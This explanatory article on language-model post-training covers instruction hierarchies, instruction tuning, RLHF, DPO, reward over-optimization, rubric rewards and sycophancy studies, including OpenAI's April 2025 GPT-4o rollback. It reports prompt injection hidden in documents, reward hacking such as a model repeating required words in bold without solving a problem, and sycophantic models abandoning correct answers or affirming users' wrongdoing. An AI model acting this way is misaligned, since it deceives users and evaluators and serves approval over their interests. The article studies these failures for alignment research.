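Developers can also mask earlier replies in a conversation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes conversations in which some earlier replies are deliberately mediocre and only the last reply is scored, so the model learns to give a good answer after a poor one without learning to imitate the poor one.

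### System messages and the order of authority

The company that builds a product on a model usually writes the system or developer message, which users often cannot see. A recipe website, for example, might use this message to instruct the agent to discuss only cooking. If a user asks for help with a tax return, the two instructions conflict.

An instruction hierarchy settles such conflicts by ranking the sources of instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) places the system message above the user's messages, and both above any text from web pages or tools. The agent on the recipe website should therefore decline the tax question and ignore any order hidden in a recipe it looks up.

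The template doesn't enforce this ranking. An untrained model treats the marker for a system message like any other token, and it learns the ranking only from examples in which the reply follows the higher-ranking message. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA hid malicious instructions in material such as support tickets and résumés that the agent had to read for a harmless task. A program checked whether the agent carried out the hidden instructions. This part of the training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and learns to favor those that score higher.

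System messages also list the tools a model can use. If tools are listed only in examples where the assistant uses one, the model never learns to answer without using the tools it is given. Xu and colleagues therefore added lists of tools to 131,557 conversations in which the assistant answers without using any.

### How many examples a model needs

In January 2023, Hugging Face concluded that instruction tuning needs only a tiny fraction of the data used in pre-training, on the order of a few hundred examples. Later that year, *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged the model's replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The paper inferred that a model learns almost everything it knows in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge to users.

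Open recipes, whose developers publish the training data, have since used far larger datasets. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) gives the size of the dataset Ai2 used for its OLMo 2 models, a version of the one from its 2024 recipe, Tülu 3.

| Recipe | Examples | Largest parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 12,700 | Replies written by people |
| LIMA (2023) | 1,000 | General questions with long answers |
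| Tülu 3, version for OLMo 2 (2024) | 939,344 | Chat, maths, code, precise instructions, safety |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | 2,152,112 | Puzzles and reasoning 22%, chat and precise instructions 21%, code 15%, maths 13%, tool use 11% |
| Apertus 1.5, text only (2026) | 3,707,851 | Multilingual chat 26%, maths and reasoning 26%, code and tools 20%, regional languages 15% |

Olmo 3's set still draws on all four sources of examples. It includes 302,406 prompts from WildChat, 89,981 from FLAN, 7,132 from OpenAssistant (a collection of conversations written by volunteers), and several hundred thousand written by language models.

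These numbers don't refute LIMA, because the newer recipes are meant to teach much more than pleasant general answers. Ai2's experiments show why the datasets grew. Ai2 fine-tuned a model on a base mix of 100,000 examples, then repeated the training with up to 100,000 more of a single kind. Adding WildChat raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, where another language model compares its replies with a reference model's, from 5.8 to 19.2. Maths examples raised a maths score from 6.6 to 14.2. Examples with precise instructions raised a score for following such instructions from 61.7 to 74.1 but lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.6. Each kind of data mostly improves its own skill and sometimes weakens another, so teaching a wide range of skills takes a mix of data.

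Even large instruction-tuning sets are small compared with pre-training data. According to *SwaFlow* (2026), one pass through Olmo 3's examples is 1.16 billion tokens, about 0.04% of the text Google collected for LaMDA. Only some of the tuning tokens count toward the loss. *Puro-2B* (2026) used a mix of 264,612 conversations based on Tülu 3, in which 82 million tokens counted, or about 311 per conversation.

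A large dataset can still contain little conversation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that only about 30,000 of their 3.7 million text examples, less than 1%, have three or more turns.

More imitation can also make a model worse. Ai2 took a version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers and trained it further on replies from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model from Alibaba. Its average score across ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When the team instead used the same replies as the better one in each pair for preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another, the average rose to 72.9. Olmo 3 could still learn from Qwen's replies when they were paired with worse ones, even though copying them no longer helped.

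### Checking instructions by program

IFEval, a benchmark that Google researchers published in 2023, relies on constraints that a program can check, such as whether a poem has 12 lines, rather than matters of opinion, such as whether the poem is good. According to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), it has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as limits on length or words that must appear.

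Suppose a prompt asks for a description of Bern in 20 to 30 words. The program's strict check splits the reply at the spaces and compares the number of pieces with the limits. If the model writes "Here is a description of Bern:" on the first line and 28 words below it, the total is 34 and the reply fails. A loose check also tests versions of the reply without the first or last line and without markers for bold type. Removing the first line leaves 28 words, so the reply passes. Both checks test only the length, so a reply that repeated the word "Bern" 28 times would pass too.

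Scores also depend on whether they count constraints or whole prompts. Suppose two prompts have two constraints each, and a model meets both in the first prompt but only one in the second. It has met 75% of the constraints but fully satisfied only 50% of the prompts. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports both kinds of accuracy.

By 2025 IFEval had become too easy. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) note that many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. They suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 types of constraint. To test this, they built IFBench, a set of 300 prompts that combine unreleased WildChat requests with 58 new types of constraint. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires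 a French word at regular intervals. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The new constraints are also harder, so the gap doesn't measure overfitting alone.

Instruction tuning seems to account for only part of a good score. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering scored 37% on IFBench after supervised fine-tuning and 47.6% after reinforcement learning. After releasing Olmo 3 in November 2025, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, according to a December update to its announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025). The resulting model, Olmo 3.1, scored 68.1%.

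A model can also learn to pass the checking program's tests while neglecting the rest of the user's request. Pyatkin and colleagues used the checks as rewards and raised one model's IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one prompt, the model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit, while including certain words and highlighting some passages. The model repeated the required words in bold and never solved the problem. When the team added a reward model that judged the whole reply, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped to 30%.

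Most requirements that users care about, such as "keep it friendly" or "don't alarm my mother", are harder to check with a program. *LIFT* (2026) partly addresses this with a benchmark that also checks whether a reply includes certain content and can apply a constraint to one part of a reply.

### What imitation leaves out

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's replies may teach only their style, as *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) argued. As *The Oracle Has Spoken* (Chen, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it, a small model learns to sound like the large one but generally cannot make up for what it failed to learn in pre-training. *SwaFlow* offers some support for this. After one pass through Olmo 3's examples, an ordinary language model with 1 billion parameters rose from 60.4% to 61.4% on multiple-choice tests, while one with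 150 million fell from 48.1% to 44.6%.

The reply to this criticism is that broad imitation and targeted practice have different effects. Ai2's maths examples more than doubled a maths score, which a change of tone could not do. Perhaps the model already had the ability and the examples only made it easier to bring out, but users benefit either way. The criticism is stronger for factual knowledge than for skills.

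Teaching a model new facts through fine-tuning can make it less accurate. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied how many of the question-and-answer training examples contained facts the model did not know. The model learned those examples more slowly than the others, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before. One explanation is that such examples train a model to state things it has no basis for. If the model gives a correct one-token answer a probability of one in a thousand, the loss for that token is 6.9, and training pushes the model to assert the answer despite that low probability.

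Gekhman and colleagues found that developers could avoid much of the harm by removing the unfamiliar examples or by stopping training before the model had learned most of them. NVIDIA rewarded Nemotron 3 Ultra for declining to answer when it was uncertain, and adjusted the reward during training because a model that declines too often is unhelpful.

Conversational skill improves unevenly too. Chen and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models from 2023 that researchers use to compare sizes. They fine-tuned five of them on 10,000 conversations from each of three datasets, and had three language models act as judges. These are some of the average scores before and after fine-tuning:

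| Measure and judge | 160 million parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence (UniEval, 0 to 1) | 0.58 → 0.87 | 0.89 → 0.96 |
| Groundedness (UniEval, 0 to 1) | 0.73 → 0.64 | 0.87 → 0.63 |
| Keeping to the context (Themis, 1 to 5) | 1.00 → 1.45 | 1.30 → 4.33 |
| Taking turns properly (GPT-4) | 1.02 → 2.29 | 1.82 → 7.25 |
| Recognizing the user's intent (GPT-4) | 1.00 → 1.65 | 1.75 → 7.56 |

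Fine-tuning helped far more than size alone, as it did with LaMDA, but the smallest model gained little on most measures. Groundedness, measured here as overlap between the reply and any background text supplied with the prompt, fell in all five models. Chen and colleagues point out that many prompts had no such text, so the drop is weak evidence that fine-tuned models ignore their sources.

The gains also deserve some doubt. GPT-4's four scores were highly correlated (0.90 to 0.99), so it may have been rating one general impression four times. Two simple measures, the variety of words in a reply and its overlap with the prompt, accounted for about half of the variation in the turn-taking scores. Much of the apparent progress in turn-taking may therefore come only from the models no longer repeating themselves. Repeating the experiment on newer models would help. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers,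 2026) announces five models that Ai2 built for such research.

Instruction tuning is also limited by its loss, which measures only the probability the model assigns to the one good reply in each example. The loss is the same whether the model gives the remaining probability to equally good replies in different words or to dangerous ones. To learn which replies are worse, and by how much, the model needs comparisons between replies.

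## Learning from people's preferences

People also find it easier to compare replies than to write demonstrations. Few crowdworkers could write a good reply to the woman waiting for her biopsy, but most could say which of two replies treats her better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason developers added preference training to instruction tuning.

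When raters compare replies instead of scoring them, it doesn't matter that one person's 5 out of 7 may be another's 6. The model can also end up writing better than its raters, because they only have to recognize a good reply. Anthropic hired professional writers to write the assistant's replies in some conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The company's researchers warn that this result may not hold for real tasks.

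Comparisons are noisy, however. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns such choices into training in four steps:

1. The current model writes two or more replies to each of many prompts.
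2. Raters pick the better reply or rank them all.
3. Developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score.
4. Developers train the agent to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores with choices, because raters never give a score. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

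P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A lead of two points gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

The loss for each pair is −log P(the preferred reply wins). If the rater chose A in this example, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction by a larger amount. Over many thousands of pairs, the reward model learns which features preferred replies tend to have.

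Only the difference between two answers' scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A single score can't show disagreement among raters. If half of them like brisk answers and half like gentle ones, the two kinds get equal scores, although hardly any rater finds them equally good.

### Rewarding the agent and holding it back

LaMDA used its predicted ratings to choose among finished candidates. RLHF changes the model itself, so that it becomes more likely to write good replies in the first place. The training program tries to maximize the average, over many prompts x and replies y, of:

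r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, π(y | x) is the probability that the agent now gives the reply, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The average of the logarithm over the agent's own replies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the agent has moved from the starting model. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

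Suppose β is 0.1 and the agent has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain reply. The penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, so the reply's score must be at least that much higher to offset it. The penalty is needed because the reward model is trained on replies that resemble the starting model's, and its scores become less reliable as replies differ more from those. The penalty also stops the agent from giving one high-scoring reply to everything.

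The usual reinforcement learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits how much the agent changes in each step.

### Two assistants from 2022

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, so rankings for 33,000 prompts gave hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these comparisons, then used it to train the agent with PPO on 31,000 prompts from customers. PPO alone lowered the agent's scores on tests such as translation and reading comprehension, so they added a term to the objective that rewarded it for still predicting pre-training text.

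Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias.

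Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the tastes of the 40 people who produced that data. However, the same two companies supplied both groups of raters.

Anthropic's crowdworkers talked with a 52-billion-parameter model and saw two replies at every turn. In one task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

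Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on data for one did much worse than chance on data for the other. Early agents recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Anthropic's researchers attributed this to their own instructions, which had crowdworkers always continue with the worse reply, so the model never saw skilful answers to harmful requests. Training on more requests for help partly fixed the problem.

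They also retrained the reward model and the agent roughly every week, using comparisons of the latest agent's replies. To test whether this helped, they trained two agents on equal amounts of data, one with comparisons of only the original model's replies and the other with a mixture that included replies from later models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second agent. A reward model needs examples of very good replies to learn to tell them apart, and a weak agent rarely writes any.

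### Skipping the reward model

RLHF requires training several models and sampling from the agent throughout. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The ideal agent π* takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of high-scoring replies. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives:

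r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible reply. But it is the same for two replies to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. That leaves a loss that contains no reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] )

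Here y_w is the reply the rater preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula for a lead of z. The first term grows as the agent becomes more likely than the starting model to write the preferred reply. The second term grows in the same way for the rejected reply, and is subtracted. A large β keeps the agent close to the starting model, because even a small change in probability then counts as a strong preference.

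Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and the agent becomes four times as likely to write the preferred reply and half as likely to write the rejected one. The difference is 0.1 × (1.39 + 0.69), or 0.21, and the loss falls to 0.59. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can also fall while both replies become less probable, provided the rejected reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

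In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's did so 57% of the time. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue is weaker. Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat a plain pre-trained Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, so they compared DPO with a stand-in, which sampled 128 replies and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well and needed far less computation to produce a reply. None of the models tested had more than 6 billion parameters.

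### Could better demonstrations do the same job?

In January 2023, Hugging Face called it an open question whether higher-quality demonstrations could match RLHF. Later that year, LIMA's good results with 1,000 examples suggested that they might.

In an earlier comparison, however, raters preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. But InstructGPT's training also used much more human work, so this doesn't show that comparisons are the better kind of data. Rafailov and colleagues came closer to a fair test by fine-tuning a model on just the preferred reply from each pair. This didn't significantly improve the model on the Reddit summaries, while DPO, using the same pairs, improved it a lot. The rejected replies evidently contained much of the information.

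*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares imitation with preference training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions. The model initially scored 51.3 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of real user requests. Training it to imitate replies from a model ten times larger lowered the score to 32.6, while preference training with the larger model as the judge raised it to 54.6. When the experiment started from the plain pre-trained model instead, imitation did better than preference training on FollowBench, a test of requests with several constraints, by 55.8% to 51.7%, but worse on the other four benchmarks.

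So demonstrations can improve a raw model a lot, but they help less, or even do harm, once the model is competent. Olmo 3's results with Qwen3's replies fit this pattern too. Recipes such as Olmo 3's still use both demonstrations and preference training.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

A reward model only approximates what people prefer, and an agent can learn to exploit its mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores "gold". It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. Then they optimized an agent against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

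At first the two rose together. Then the gold score levelled off and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. This is over-optimization, and for a method that samples n replies and keeps the one the proxy likes best, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and by d = 5 the agent is no better than the starting model. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and that form then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

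Larger proxy reward models and more training data delayed the decline in gold score. The KL penalty stopped the agent closer to its starting point, but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over that range, the data increases 500-fold but the square root of the logarithm rises by only 40%. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is therefore a slow way to make a reward model safe to optimize.

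DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that its win rates rise and then fall along a similar curve, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. All three studies used a model in place of human judgement, so the exact curves may differ for people.

### Feedback from principles and checklists

Developers can also have a language model make the comparisons. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) started with an assistant trained on human feedback about helpfulness only, and a list of principles written in plain English. The model criticized and revised its own replies using these principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions. Then a model judged which of two replies better fitted a given principle. These judgements replaced human labels for harmlessness in training the reward model,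 and the resulting agent was at least as harmless as one trained on human labels.

Having a model judge responses against written principles is cheap, and anyone can read the principles and argue with them, which is hard to do with 44,000 choices made by crowdworkers. But the principles take effect only as the judging model interprets them, including when it misinterprets them.

General principles also give little guidance on a particular request. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes how to write separate criteria for each of 130,000 requests from WildChat. Several small models answer the request, some of them badly, and a larger model lists the ways a reply could fail and gives each a weight. The larger model then grades new replies on every item, with help from a program where code can check the item exactly. In each pair of replies, the one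 with the higher weighted average is preferred, and these pairs are used to train a model with DPO.

One request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a jumble of several languages. With a checklist of two items, whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was a complete translation, the same judge gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

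Checklist training was the only method in the study that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. The paper's title still claims too much, because one conventional reward model raised the AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 44.8, while checklists raised it to 36.2.

By 2026 researchers were using checklists, which they often call rubrics, directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives a typical formula:

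reward = Σ wⱼzⱼ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here zⱼ is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the warning signs, 3 for saying when to see a doctor, 2 for plain language, and −4 for inventing a dose. A plainly written reply that names the warning signs and invents a dose scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10, or 0.3. *ARES* (2026) argues that such rewards suit health questions because an answer can be accurate but unclear, or be clear but omit the risks, and a single verdict would not distinguish the two.

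Agents over-optimize rubrics as well. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the grading. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, the checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria for which the agent had newly earned credit. That was early in training, and the share later rose to 65%. The grader's most common error was giving credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion. With a stronger grader, the share of rejected criteria stayed between 15% and 21%.

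Even with better grading, judges who saw only the replies preferred the original model, although judges who used the rubric preferred the trained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria reward a reply for including something, so an agent can raise its score by adding more claims. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes checking for such exploitation every 20 training steps by grading replies to unfamiliar questions twice, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family.

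### Preferences about whole conversations

Most preference data compares single replies. Even when a pair consists of two long conversations, the conversations usually differ only in the last turn. Anything the earlier turns add to or subtract from a reward model's scores then cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula, so training teaches the model little about what makes a conversation go well. Asking people to compare whole conversations would help, but that takes much longer.

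Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, generated such pairs automatically. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, continue the opening of an existing conversation twice, playing both the user and the assistant for up to five turns. In one version the assistant answered normally. In the other it secretly changed each request into a related but different one and answered that instead, so the conversation stayed fluent but the answers didn't address what the user had asked.

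The team added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model on the mixture. They then used it to pick the best of up to eight replies at each turn of a three-turn conversation. Gemini rated these conversations above those chosen by a reward model trained without the new pairs, and the advantage generally grew with the number of replies to choose from. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test made up mainly of single replies, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

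That supports the diagnosis, but only for short conversations, and the same model wrote the training pairs and judged the outcome. In the bad conversations, the agent fails only by answering the wrong question. A reward model could learn to detect that and still miss when an agent contradicts what it said ten turns earlier.

Deployed chats are another source, because they show how real users react. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million BlenderBot replies from its public website. They trained classifiers to predict the user's next reaction, had BlenderBot write 20 candidates, and picked the one with the best prediction. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original system's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for bad behaviour. The lead is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

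| Reaction that counted as good | Lead over original | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| User wrote back | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 5 words and seemed joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

These signals cost nothing to label, and they come from the people the system is meant to serve. Two of the three also produced better replies. But they measure engagement, and one way to make people write back is to provoke them. Selecting for joy avoided that, though Pang and colleagues note that avoiding controversy may keep a chatbot from discussing serious matters such as injustice. A user who gets the right train time may also close the window without replying, which would count as a failure under the first signal.

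## When people approve of replies that do not help them

A rating records what someone thinks of a reply just after reading it, but much of the benefit or harm comes later. A woman waiting for her biopsy might prefer a comforting reply at midnight and regret that choice later in the week, but preference training uses the rating she gave at midnight.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. An agent may give up a correct answer because the user doubts it, or praise a bad poem because the user wrote it. It may also endorse something the user did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy. An agent can endorse a user's actions even while contradicting what they say, as when it answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right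 for you". Social sycophancy is the hardest form to detect, because there is usually no reference answer for how someone should have behaved.

### Giving way, praising and repeating mistakes

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked for comments on arguments, poems and maths solutions, sometimes adding that they really liked or really disliked the piece. Comments on the same piece became more positive or more negative to match the stated opinion.

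The assistants also deferred to users on facts. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, but when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologized and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Even when users suggested a wrong answer hesitantly, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet if asked.

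### How a slight preference can grow

To find out whether human feedback was a cause, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these descriptions. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed a reply's chances by more than about 6 percentage points.

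Optimization can magnify a small bias in raters' choices. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 56% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeable reply's score is higher by log(0.56 / 0.44), or 0.24. The ideal agent under the RLHF objective then multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by exp(0.24 / β). If β is 0.1, that is a factor of 11, so a model that used to write each reply half the time would write the agreeable one 92% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and any reward for truthfulness counteracts this bias when the user is wrong.

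The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a related weakness. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions, each paired with a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. It scored that reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher still, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply above that correction 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose truthful replies less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold these beliefs themselves, so they erred because they couldn't tell which reply was right, not because they were flattered.

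During reinforcement learning against this reward model, Claude 2 increasingly gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes. But when the same reward model was used to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

A later study gives a more complicated picture of the human data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They had a language model grade how agreeable replies were and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They used Anthropic's comparisons, votes from Chatbot Arena (a website where visitors compare two models' replies), and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.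 The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies in a comparison were most often equally agreeable. This weakens the idea that people always reward flattery. The exception is Chatbot Arena's voters, who strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, perhaps because they were judging replies to their own messages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these comparisons, so they did not test how much training would amplify the bias.

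Researchers tested whether a model judge can also bias a dialogue agent towards inappropriate agreement. They had Claude write grading rubrics for 20 values they had picked as likely to cause problems, such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After reinforcement learning with such rubrics, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics rewarded the opposite values. The gap was small but grew steadily during training. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions.

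### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that many ChatGPT users talked to. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system message that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

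OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

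OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. But such tests rely on thumbs ratings, users' preferences and usage patterns. The update had been trained partly on the same kind of signal, so a good result was weak evidence that the replies helped anyone. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally but had no test for it in its release process. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

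Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even when A/B tests look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to announce even subtle updates. In its first account, OpenAI said it would let users choose between personalities and give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better target than a thumbs-up but still a form of approval.

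### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues measured how common social sycophancy is and what it does to users. They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

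These rates don't exactly describe ordinary conversations. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the paper, that the models had to answer the Reddit posts with one of two verdicts, so they could not give a mixed reply. For general requests for advice, the rate counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which were 885 out of 3,027 for the median model.

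The experiments on people are stronger evidence. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a dilemma and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The changes compare approving replies with disapproving ones:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
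| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dilemma, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as from an AI or a person | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Making amends meant apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

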